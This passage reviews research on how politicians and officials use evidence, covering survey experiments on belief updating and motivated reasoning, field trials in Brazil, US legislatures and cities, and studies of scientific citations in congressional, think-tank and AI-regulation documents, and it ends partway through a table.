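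As in the job-training example, the weight is the change in a person's prediction divided by the gap between the original prediction and the new information. On average, officials put 24.8 per cent weight on their colleagues' forecast and 35.5 per cent on the researchers' estimate. The average official initially expected test scores to rise by about 0.03 standard deviations. With a weight of 35.5 per cent, an official who started there and learned that researchers had found a gain of 0.25 would move to about 0.11.

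This is less than Bayes' rule implies. The officials said they were very unsure, and the researchers' estimate was precise, with a standard error of about 0.05. Even an official with a standard deviation of only 0.2, far surer than the average participant, should have given the estimate about 95 per cent of the weight. Doubts about whether the estimate applied to the city in question would explain some of the shortfall. If this official thought the city might differ from the average by 0.2, the right weight would drop to about 49 per cent. Stating uncertainty as a set of probabilities is also hard, so the officials may have been more confident than their answers implied.

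Six weeks later, officials who had seen only the researchers' number gave it a weight of 7.2 per cent, while those who had also read the explanation still gave it 20.2 per cent. The first group had mostly gone back to what they thought before, although nothing in the experiment had given them a reason to. Explaining how the method worked helped officials keep using what a study had found, although a fact about method had not helped them choose between studies.

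The change in belief had no visible effect on the officials' priorities. When the follow-up survey asked them to rank issues for their own agencies, those who had read the explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher than the others did, even in places like the city in the question. They may have had good reasons, since someone can accept that charter schools raise maths scores and still think teacher shortages are more urgent.

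### One patient and a complaint rate

Legislators told interviewers that tragic stories outweigh research. Cruz (2025) tested a similar claim in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, using about 300 elected officials in Chile, nearly all of them local. Every official read about Jorge, who had recently been treated at the local public hospital. Half read that his experience had been very bad but that only about 1 per cent of the hospital's users complained. The other half read that it had been excellent but that about 20 per cent complained. The officials then rated the hospital from 1 to 10.

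The hospital with the unhappy patient scored 4.3, while the hospital with the happy patient scored 6.8 despite having twenty times as many complaints. The first hospital should have scored higher. Its 1 per cent complaint rate already allows for some bad experiences, and one more patient's account adds almost nothing to a figure based on all patients.

Ordinary Chileans who read the same text gave similar answers. The officials were, if anything, harsher on the hospital that had treated Jorge badly, rating it 4.3, compared with 4.8 from the public and 5.0 from those members of the public with higher education.

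The design has some weaknesses, several of which Cruz discusses. The story and the statistic changed together, and no group saw only one of them, so the experiment can show which had the stronger effect but not how large either effect was. The story also always came first. Cruz cites Chilean surveys in which about 17 per cent of patients were dissatisfied with their treatment, so a hospital with a rate of 20 per cent might have seemed ordinary to readers, and a reported rate of 1 per cent might have seemed too good to believe. An official who doesn't know the normal complaint rate may sensibly rely on the story because it is easier to interpret.

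Cruz also tested memory by having officials read either about a man's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained, and later write down what they could recall. On a scale from 0 to 2, recall scored 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the percentage. Another test found that a personal headline made no significant difference to which news article politicians chose to read, but around 80 per cent chose the article on drought however the headline was written, which left little room for a difference to appear.

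The memory result may matter more than the hospital ratings. Legislators often hear testimony months before they vote. If they forget the number but remember the story, the story will influence them more when they vote than it did on the day of the hearing. This would fit the experiment with American education officials, in which the researchers' bare estimate faded, though nobody in that experiment read a story for comparison.

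Quantitative evidence is sometimes more persuasive than an anecdote. Researchers gave civil servants in Pakistan evidence in favour of various government policies, using either an anecdote or a quantitative finding from a representative survey or an experiment. Both raised support, but the quantitative evidence raised it significantly more on average. It was especially effective for lowering customs tariffs and privatising the postal service. For a scheme to monitor teachers' attendance, the anecdote, a parent's remarks about their child's school, was more effective.

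The Pakistani civil servants saw one kind of evidence at a time, and it always supported the policy, whereas the Chilean officials saw a story and a number that contradicted each other. People can find a number persuasive on its own and still give it less weight than a conflicting story like Jorge's. Legislators usually have to weigh numbers against competing evidence, so the Chilean result is probably more relevant to them.

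### Legislators with daughters

Researchers cannot randomly assign life experiences to politicians, and simply comparing politicians with different experiences does not isolate the effect of those experiences. If legislators who have been poor vote for higher welfare payments, that may be because they were poor, or because people with that background tend to join certain parties and represent certain districts.

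In a 2008 study of the US Congress, the economist Ebonya Washington compared members who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Because parents do not normally choose the sex of their children, this difference is largely luck. Washington therefore treated it as a natural experiment, roughly equivalent to a randomised trial. She found that each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights.

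If the effect is real, it is striking, because reproductive rights are the sort of issue on which state legislators told Bogenschneider's team that research has little influence. The comparison is not fully random, since some couples keep having children until they have a boy or a girl. The mechanism is also unclear. Daughters might teach a legislator facts about women's lives, or they might change how much he cares about facts he already knew. Only the first involves evidence, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to the second.

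### Reading evidence against one's own side

Politicians also start with political beliefs, which may come partly from experience and partly from their party. Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. As the job-training example shows, a politician who resists a study is not necessarily doing this. Political scientists in Denmark therefore tested for motivated reasoning by asking politicians a question with only one right answer.

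In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part. The councillors saw a small table on parents' satisfaction with two schools and said which school did better. The table gave numbers of parents rather than percentages, so the councillors had to do some arithmetic. (In a made-up example, 84 satisfied parents out of 100 is a better result than 150 out of 200.) In every version, 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other.

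When the schools were labelled only "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. Other councillors saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private. Whether private companies should provide public services is a long-standing dispute in Danish politics, and the councillors had already given their views on it. In this experiment and a parallel one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the correct answer strongly suited their views, compared with 38 to 61 per cent when it most contradicted them.

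The question was about the figures in the table, which weakens the Bayesian defence that councillors were combining those figures with what they already knew about public and private schools. A further test, on rehabilitation after surgery, weakens it more. Some councillors saw one comparison and others saw three or five, all favouring the same provider. More evidence should have brought the two sides together, but when the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its supporters and its opponents widened from 28 points to 50, mainly because supporters answered correctly more often. The corresponding change when the public provider was better was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that extra evidence did not help.

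Another experiment, on care for the elderly, tested whether councillors would show less bias if they had to justify their answers. Similar demands had reduced various biases in earlier research on ordinary citizens. Some of the 889 councillors learned in advance that they would have to justify their answer to a person who disagreed. This widened the gap between those who liked the result and those who disliked it from 35 points to 54. Among Danish citizens, the gap appeared to shrink. The effect on politicians came from those who had held office for at least five years, which suggests that they had learned to treat a request for justification as an invitation to defend their side. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison. Both projects also emailed the same councillors at about the same time, so they should not count as two independent samples.

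### Evidence that politicians do listen

In other experiments, politicians appear more open-minded. The political scientist Nathan Lee presented elected US officials with evidence on needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified crops. According to Nakajima's summary, the officials listened to expert advice even on these controversial subjects.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication, and three colleagues describe a similar finding. They recruited 232 elected local officials, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members. Each official read about two of four policies. Of the four, conservatives tend to like stand-your-ground laws (which concern self-defence) and focused deterrence (a way of policing), while liberals tend to like rent control and cash assistance. The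 evidence was real, and the researchers chose at random whether it was strong or weak.

Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. A one-point rise would move an official from neutral to mildly in favour, which is a large effect for a few sentences in an online survey.

The Danish and American experiments measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Danish councillors had to read a table correctly, and the researchers counted errors, whereas the American officials said how much they supported a policy. Suppose strong evidence for cash assistance moved liberals by a point and a half and conservatives by half a point. The average shift would be one point, which would look like open-mindedness even though the conservatives had discounted the evidence heavily. There is some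 sign of this in the results, since conservatives were less persuaded by the evidence on cash assistance even when it was strong. On two of the other policies, though, ideology made little difference to how officials judged the evidence.

The samples may also account for some of the gap. The Danish team chose a dispute that councillors regularly fight about, and 39 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Bergan and colleagues drew their 232 officials from a database of more than 15,000. If they emailed most of those people, the few who replied may be unusually interested in research. But their participants were elected politicians and rent control is a contentious subject, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to who took part.

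Their results are harder to reconcile with those of the People Lab, where the quality of a study made almost no difference. The meaning of "strong" matters here. Bergan and colleagues defined strong evidence as several studies with large samples, and weak evidence as one small study or an anecdote. The weak message on cash assistance cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama, and the strong one cited scholarly reviews which found that such programmes do not reduce work. The messages therefore differed in the amount and content of the evidence as well as its quality. In the People Lab's experiment, "randomised experiment" was one of 15 lines in a table, and the other lines varied independently of it. Officials may respond to a whole body of research but overlook a label describing one study's design.

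The size of the reported effect probably matters too. In *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, a study of 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies, politicians treated imprecise and correlational findings as somewhat less informative than better ones. But when the effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. That would explain why education officials who could not see any results paid attention to the size of a study, while city and county staff who could see the results paid little attention to it. It also suggests that the weak evidence in Bergan's experiment might have persuaded many more people if it had reported a very large effect.

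## Field experiments on delivering research to officials

A field experiment is a randomised trial of people doing their real jobs. Researchers randomly choose which mayors hear about a study, or which bills a legislator is briefed on, and then observe what those officials do. In most of the experiments described so far, officials instead judged imaginary programmes or answered questions about a short text, and no policy depended on their responses.

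For a study to change a policy directly, an official has to get hold of it, pay attention to it, come to believe something new, and act on that belief. The process can fail at any of these steps (access, attention, belief and adoption), and few trials cover all four.

### What politicians will give up to learn a result

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues report two experiments they ran with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, whose conferences attract thousands of local politicians. Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local services and spending, so a mayor who changes their mind can often change the policy.

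One experiment was about programmes for young children. Research assistants approached people during breaks at 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018, and 764 officials agreed to take part in a half-hour session on a tablet. About half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. This was closer to a laboratory experiment than a field experiment, but the officials had something real to lose.

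Each official first predicted how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice the test-score gain associated with an extra year of high school in Brazil. The team then offered to sell them the result of a real study, telling them only its location and sample size. The four studies on offer were small ones from Jamaica and Michigan and large ones from Colombia and the United States as a whole.

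Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a chance to win a trip to the United States, and stated the most tickets they would give up to see the result. The tablet then drew a random price in tickets. If the price was no higher than the official's limit, the official paid it and saw the result. The limit determined whether officials bought the result but not how much they paid, so they could not gain by understating it.

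The average limit was 45 tickets. By letting some officials trade tickets for gift cards, the team valued this at about US$36, or less than 1 per cent of a mayor's monthly wage. Ninety-nine per cent of officials were willing to give up some tickets. It is hard to judge how much this shows, since they had been given the tickets only minutes earlier. Officials who would give up some of their chance of winning a holiday might still refuse to spend municipal money on research.

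### How far the results moved them

The price was usually zero, so 80 to 90 per cent of officials saw the result whatever they had offered. This let the team measure the reactions of ordinary participants as well as the keenest. Officials gave the first study's result an average weight of 37 per cent, very close to the weight that American education officials gave researchers' estimates in Nakajima's experiment. They gave a further study on the same subject a weight of 26 per cent.

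Twenty-eight per cent of officials did not change their prediction, 43 per cent moved part of the way towards the study's result, 13 per cent overshot it and 15 per cent moved in the wrong direction. Some of the unchanged predictions are due to rounding, because the tablet accepted predictions only in steps of 0.1. An official who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. But rounding probably does not explain all of them, and it is a little strange that so many officials would pay for a result and then ignore it.

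The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest. They offered about 9 per cent more tickets for the large studies. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If only sample size mattered, the weight officials gave the study relative to their own beliefs should have been about 11 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was 1.8 times as high. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since even a very large foreign study leaves doubt about what would happen in a Brazilian town.

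The Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' experiment gave no more weight to studies from Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones, which surprised the researchers. The officials whom Vivalt and colleagues surveyed had strongly preferred studies from their own country, but Hjort and colleagues had no comparable Brazilian study to offer.

The team also found little sign of motivated reasoning. Officials responded to disappointing results about as much as to encouraging ones, and were no more receptive to results that confirmed their expectations. The Danish councillors did far worse, but they were reading about a dispute where they had already taken sides.

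At the end of the experiment, officials could bid for practical advice on running an early-childhood programme. Those who had come to expect larger effects because of the study they happened to see bid more. This is some evidence that changing officials' beliefs affects what they want to do, but it doesn't show that they would go on to open a nursery.

### Inviting mayors to a talk about tax reminders

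In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues examined whether mayors changed a real policy. Newly elected and re-elected mayors attended a convention in Brasília in October and November 2016, before their terms began. The study covered 1,818 of them, all from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The team randomly chose 881 and invited them by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue.

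The session lasted 45 minutes. A Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is and described letters that remind people to pay their taxes. She then presented results from randomised trials. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10 per cent, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent. The mayors saw a template letter, asked questions and took away a short written summary.

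Of the mayors the team invited, 37.9 per cent came. Hjort and colleagues consider this fairly high because some contact details were out of date and the mayors could have spent the time networking or at another session.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. In the control group, 32 per cent said their municipality sent some kind of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

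That figure does not come from comparing mayors who attended with mayors who stayed away. Younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to attend, and they might have sent more letters anyway. The team instead compared everyone it had invited with everyone it had not, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who came. Almost none of the control group attended, so the invitation raised attendance by about 37 percentage points, and:

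effect of an invitation = 10.3 × 0.37 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

For anyone planning to send research to officials, the 3.8-percentage-point effect of being invited is more relevant than the 10.3-point effect of attending, because they can choose whom to invite but not who turns up. Inviting all 881 mayors would have led about 33 more municipalities to send reminders, or one for every 26 invitations. This may still be excellent value, since the only expense is some emails and a few talks.

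The 10.3-point estimate is also rather uncertain, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 21. Nobody inspected the letters, so the result relied on what officials said by telephone. Results were similar whether mayors or tax officials answered, which is reassuring because the tax officials had less reason to flatter the researchers. The interviewers also checked whether people were listening by asking if the reminders informed taxpayers that Brazil had reformed its constitution in 1988. Leaving out everyone who said yes lowered the estimate slightly, to 9.3 points.

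### Did the research persuade them?

A mayor who heard the talk and then sent letters may not have cared about the trials. Hjort and colleagues discuss several other explanations:

- The mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist. About a third of the control group already used reminders, so the idea was not obscure, but it could have been new to many of the others.
- The session may have made them think harder about unpaid taxes in general. If so, one might expect them to have tried other remedies too, but the session had no detectable effect on the use of financial incentives for paying on time.
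- A plain recommendation from the same organisers, with no evidence attached, might have worked just as well.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out, because no group of mayors received a recommendation alone. The best evidence against it is that beliefs changed too. More than a year after the session, interviewers asked how much reminders would raise compliance. People in the control group missed the figure given in the session, 12 per cent, by an average of seven points, and attending reduced that error by 1.4 points. Tax officials' estimates also improved, although the officials had not been invited, so some mayors seem to have passed the information on. These results show that people remembered the figure to some extent, but not that mayors acted because of it.

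Hjort and colleagues also note that the letters may have displaced another useful policy. That would make the session less valuable, but it would not change the finding that the session affected what municipalities did.

### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

A legislator cannot adopt a policy alone, so a trial in a legislature has to measure something else. The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured cosponsorship, in which legislators publicly add their names to a colleague's bill. As a doctoral student, he offered to intern unpaid for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, in a Southern US state that he does not name. They accepted because it was free labour, he recalled in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

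In 2015 Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. Each legislator received four of the briefings, chosen at random. They got a page of research on each bill and discussed all four with him in about 15 minutes. Zelizer could compare each legislator's support for the bills covered in their briefings with their support for the rest.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports that the briefings raised cosponsorship by 60 per cent. That increase is from a low base, because few legislators cosponsor any given bill. In the interview, he described the effect as modest, with one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to.

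One bill had a drafting flaw, and the intern's briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. If the meetings had only drawn attention to the bill or made legislators want to please the intern, support should have gone up. The content of the briefings therefore seems to have mattered, although this is a single bill.

The briefings made legislators who were already inclined to support a bill more likely to do so but did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it, so Zelizer concludes that the information polarised them. The briefings worked best when the person giving them and the person receiving them were similar.

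He returned in 2016 to test whether information spreads between legislators. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and he had noticed that their assistants talked all day. When he briefed one legislator, the effect on the officemate was about 60 per cent as large as the effect on the legislator he briefed. Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed for the same podcast, found something similar in Congress. When a member joins a committee in mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with them about four more times over the session. A briefing may therefore reach more people than the researcher meets. But if the control group hears the information second-hand, the trial will underestimate the briefing's effect.

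More cosponsors do not guarantee that a bill becomes law. Zelizer's favourite example was a bill to help students in military training, whose extra classes used up their state scholarships before they could graduate. Almost nobody could object to the idea, but the bill would have cost perhaps half a million dollars a year, and it failed.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Zelizer chose the bills and wrote the briefings himself. Staff at the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme run from Pennsylvania State University, instead start by interviewing congressional offices about their priorities. They then assemble and train researchers who work on those subjects, and arrange meetings. Afterwards, the researchers may write a summary, speak at a briefing or comment on a draft bill.

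In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme during the 2019–2020 Congress, on policies for children and families. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a control group that received publicly available research material. They also randomised 226 researchers to test whether the programme would make academics more willing to engage with Congress.

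After about six months, staff in the programme's offices rated research 7 per cent higher as a help in understanding issues (conceptual use). There was no significant difference in how much they valued it for making particular decisions (instrumental use) or for defending and attacking proposals (symbolic use). The 7 per cent difference reflects only what staff said about research. It barely reached statistical significance and was one of three differences the team tested, so it could easily be due to chance.

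The other main outcome is more objective. The team read the bills that the offices introduced and noted which contained language about research. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, but Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices introduced one with research language. Across both groups, 65 per cent of offices did so. If the groups were the same size, the result could mean 72 per cent of the programme's offices against 58 per cent of the others or, if the reported difference is in percentage points, 77 per cent against 54.

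Later accounts have overstated this result. A member of the team wrote in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) that legislators in the programme introduced 23 per cent more bills that refer to research. The original paper counted offices, so an office with ten such bills counted the same as an office with one. The article's title also refers to policies, but the trial measured bills introduced, and most bills in any Congress never become policy.

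Research language is also a loose measure, because it included calls for further studies as well as citations and statistics. A bill that asks an agency to study a problem may be a sensible response to ignorance or a way to delay action. The researchers who took part still seem to have benefited. They kept up their contacts with policymakers, while researchers in the control group dealt with policymakers less often over the same months.

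### Cities that ignored their own results

Lack of access cannot explain why a government fails to use the results of a trial it ran itself. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped American cities run randomised trials of "nudges". These were small changes to official messages, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid traffic fine. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos spent a year emailing and telephoning 30 cities to find out what had become of 73 such trials.

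Conditions strongly favoured adoption, because city staff had helped to design the messages, lawyers had cleared them, and the trials took place among each city's own residents. The nudges raised the rate of the response the cities wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent. Yet the cities adopted the new wording after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted it after 30 per cent of trials with a positive and statistically significant result, and after 25 per cent of trials where it appeared to do nothing or to backfire. But adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third. That difference was not statistically significant, though with so few trials DellaVigna and colleagues could have missed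 a moderate effect.

What mattered much more was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial:

| Type of message | Trials | Nudge adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city already sent it and changed the wording | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| The city sent it for the first time in the trial | 52 | 6 | 12% |

The gap in adoption rates between these two groups was 55 percentage points. Researchers and practitioners whom the team had asked for forecasts expected a gap of only 11 points, though they predicted the overall adoption rate quite well.

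DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference in adoption between existing and new letters to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every year, somebody only has to replace the text. But somebody has to find staff for a letter created for a trial and make it part of the routine, and usually nobody does. After trials of new messages, cities that didn't adopt the nudge had stopped sending any message at all, rather than switching to a different wording.

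Other explanations fit less well. The gap was about the same for online messages, so printing costs cannot be the main reason. It also appeared between trials in the same city, which rules out better-run cities as the reason. But nobody assigned messages at random to be old or new, so some unmeasured difference between them could still explain part of the gap.

Evidence did seem to matter where it could be applied to an existing routine. Among messages that cities already sent, adoption was 90 per cent after a statistically significant result and 45 per cent otherwise, though there were only 21 such trials, so these figures must represent roughly nine out of ten and five out of 11. Some departments also used the wording in other messages or ran their own trials. This looser borrowing, closer to conceptual use, was more strongly related to how well the nudge had worked.

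The team then asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges. The employees put attention from senior decision-makers first, ahead of money or staff, and rated stronger evidence and reminders least helpful. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities obtained about a third of the improvement that adopting every nudge that worked would have produced.

The same thing may have happened in Brazil. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data on tax reminders, the talk appeared more persuasive in municipalities that were already sending letters. But this result depends on the choice of model, and another model fitted the data about as well.

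### Emails to state legislators about AI

Most of these trials dealt with long-established policy areas. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether legislators respond to information about a new technology. Working with a think tank on AI, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Every email included an invitation to a webinar that December.

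The emails came in six versions, assigned at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had one version that stressed economic and technological competition and another that stressed ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

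Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The difference between them was too small to show that either worked better. It made no difference whether the email was about competition or ethics.

An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. The percentages are increases on the control group's rate, so if a hypothetical 10 per cent of control offices had engaged, the rates would have been 12.8 per cent for information and 13.4 per cent for stories. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so Schiff and Schiff go beyond their data when they call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information in an article for a London School of Economics blog. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity and then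 rely on the fact sheet when writing a bill. Some of the increase may also have occurred because the control email linked to an organisation's home page, which is seldom as tempting as a fact sheet or a news story.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, and so did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The trial took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when legislators may have rarely received emails about AI. Since then, many states have passed AI laws and the subject has become much more familiar in politics. If legislators with less experience of AI are more curious about it, the same emails would probably attract less interest today. But legislators who are about to vote on an AI bill have more reason to open a fact sheet, and it is unclear from the 2021 results which effect is larger.

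### Why cheap and uncontested policies are the easy case

The trials measured quite different things, and only the one on tax reminders followed officials all the way from an invitation to a policy:

| Trial | Access | Attention | Belief | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-childhood studies, Brazil | Offer of a result | Tickets bid | New predictions | Not measured |
| Tax reminders, Brazil | Invitation to a talk | Attendance | Estimates over a year later | Reminders in use |
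| Veterans' bills, US state | Personal briefing | Not measured | Not measured | Cosponsorship, some votes |
| Children and families, US Congress | Meetings with researchers | Not measured | Opinions of research | Text of new bills |
| Nudges, US cities | The city's own trial | Not measured | Not measured | Wording in use |
| AI emails, US states | Email | Clicks and webinar | Not measured | Not measured |

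Tax reminders are close to an ideal policy for this purpose. They cost little, raise money the mayor can spend, face no organised opposition and can be introduced without winning a vote. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly for these reasons, and they warn that the result may not apply to policies that are expensive, technically difficult or politically sensitive. Even for tax reminders, it took about 26 invitations to produce one change. Veterans' bills are popular and attract little attention, so legislators who hear about one are unlikely to have a settled opinion or a donor to worry about.

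Nearly every step from research to policy is harder when the policy is costly or controversial. Officials who dislike the idea have less reason to attend a talk about it, and the Danish experiments suggest that those who do attend may misread the figures. Officials who are persuaded still have to find the money and defeat the opposition. A law that made AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities would face most of these difficulties, as well as opposition from some of the companies paying for the tests. The 10-point effect of a talk about tax letters is therefore no reason to expect a similar effect from a talk about AI risk.

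Judging by the American cities, technical evidence on AI might influence policy more easily where a regulator already requires companies to report certain tests. New research can then change the list of tests, much as a trial changed the wording of an annual letter. Without such a requirement, somebody has to create an office, a budget and a procedure before the research can change anything. An analogy from letters about parking fines and utility bills is weak evidence, but the cities had trouble starting new things, and AI regulation involves a great deal of that.

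A trial that compares officials who received research with officials who did not will also miss the effect of an idea that spreads through newspapers, conversations and other people's speeches, because the idea reaches both groups. Even if it changed the mind of every legislator, the trial would find no difference between the groups.

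## What citations in government documents show

Government documents record research use by thousands of officials over decades, far more than any trial could cover. Committee reports, regulations and think-tank papers often include references, so an investigator can tally which studies the writers cited and see how this has changed. The writers were not answering a researcher's questions, as interviewees are, though they did expect colleagues and opponents to read their work.

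### Matching documents to papers

Large studies often start from Overton, a database of policy documents that records the papers each one cites. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, combined it with Dimensions, a catalogue of 122 million scientific publications. Overton shows which papers a committee report cites, and Dimensions gives each paper's field and date, how often other scientists have cited it, and whether it is a preprint.

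A follow-up paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), reports matching 94.6 per cent of the scientific references in congressional documents and 90.5 per cent of those in think-tank documents. These percentages exclude research that a document mentions without giving a reference, as when a report says only that "studies have shown" something.

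### What a reference leaves out

A citation shows that someone who worked on a document knew of a paper, but not that the paper changed anyone's mind. A committee usually reports on a bill after its members have settled what the bill will do, so many of its citations may be symbolic. Officials also cannot cite research whose ideas reached them second-hand. Citation counts therefore overstate the influence of research in some documents and understate it in others, and readers cannot tell which from the counts alone.

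It can also be hard to tell who did the citing. Much of the congressional material in Furnas and colleagues' study consists of hearing transcripts and written statements from witnesses. A professor who testifies and supplies 40 references adds 40 citations to the committee's total, even if no member reads them. The majority party has the most say over who testifies, so the count may reflect whom its members invite more than what they read.

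Comparisons between groups are safer than totals, because if Democratic and Republican staff add references after the fact to the same extent, this will not create a difference between them.

### Research that both parties cite

Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share that cited at least one scientific paper rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations to science over the next two-year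 Congress.

The two sides also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6 per cent cited by both. This figure overstates the divide, because many papers have only one citation and so cannot be shared. Furnas and colleagues therefore estimated the overlap expected if party made no difference. They shuffled the party labels among the citations at random, keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party the same, and counted the papers cited by both sides. For example, if the parties cited equally often, a paper with two citations would have one from each party half the time, and a paper with five would have at least one from each about 94 per cent of the time.

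| Papers | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All cited papers | 5–6% | 12–13% |
| At least two citations in congressional documents | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| At least two citations in think-tank documents | 20.5% | 50.6% |

The two sides cited roughly half as many papers in common as expected by chance. In Congress, the overlap reached the expected level only for papers with at least 14 citations, and among think tanks it did not reach that level at any citation count.

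Some of the difference arises because the parties work on different issues, but it persists when they write about the same one. Furnas and colleagues compared two documents on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited research on how it affects employment. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. A legislator would want to know about both effects. Each think tank may have chosen its position first and its references second, but the reading may also have shaped the position, since someone who had read mostly about job losses might oppose a higher minimum wage for that reason.

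Trust may explain part of the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 people in and around American government, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues also suggest that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may study the issues that Democrats care about and leave Republicans with less to cite. They found no sign that Republican committees made up for this by relying more on witnesses from outside research.

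In the follow-up, the shortfall was especially large in computer science, where both sides cited the same papers at only 20 to 25 per cent of the expected rate, compared with about half in economics. The papers that both sides did cite tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, and were less often preprints. Much of the technical evidence on AI risk is new and in preprints, so it might be less likely to be cited by both parties. But the congressional data stop before the release of ChatGPT, computer science covers much besides AI, and state legislators of both parties had similar general worries about AI in 2021.

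The papers that only one party's committees cited were about eight years old on average, which is a problem in itself. A committee that cited AI research of that age today would be relying on work from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

### Who gives regulators evidence about AI

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite written comments from anyone, and consider the comments before issuing the final version. Agencies may also ask for comments before proposing a regulation, through a request for information. The public file for each proposal or request is called a docket.

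In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies, choosing dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The table for one of their main models has only 26 dockets, so the others may have had no comments that met the team's criteria. They used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 comments. In a test on comments marked up by hand, the language model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct.

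The team selected the 2,664 comments from an initial 13,698. It dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain much of substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and the rest averaged 184 words. The team also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which seem to have little effect on regulators. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, compared the requests in such campaigns with the changes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made to its rules, and 54 per cent did not match on any of five points.

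Dropping short comments makes sense in a study of citations, but it limits the results to long, formal comments, which reveal little about the public. The remaining individuals each wrote at least two pages about AI regulation, so ordinary members of the public probably cite even less than the study suggests. The team also excluded extra files attached to comments, so if a company attached its own research report instead of citing it, the report was not counted.

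Of the 26,540 citations that the team classified, 54 per cent were to websites, 20 per cent to research articles, 19 per cent to government material and 6 per cent to legal sources. Tran and colleagues then compared commenters who had written the same amount:

| Commenter | All sources, compared with a business | Research articles, compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 8.16 times |
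| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 3.39 times |
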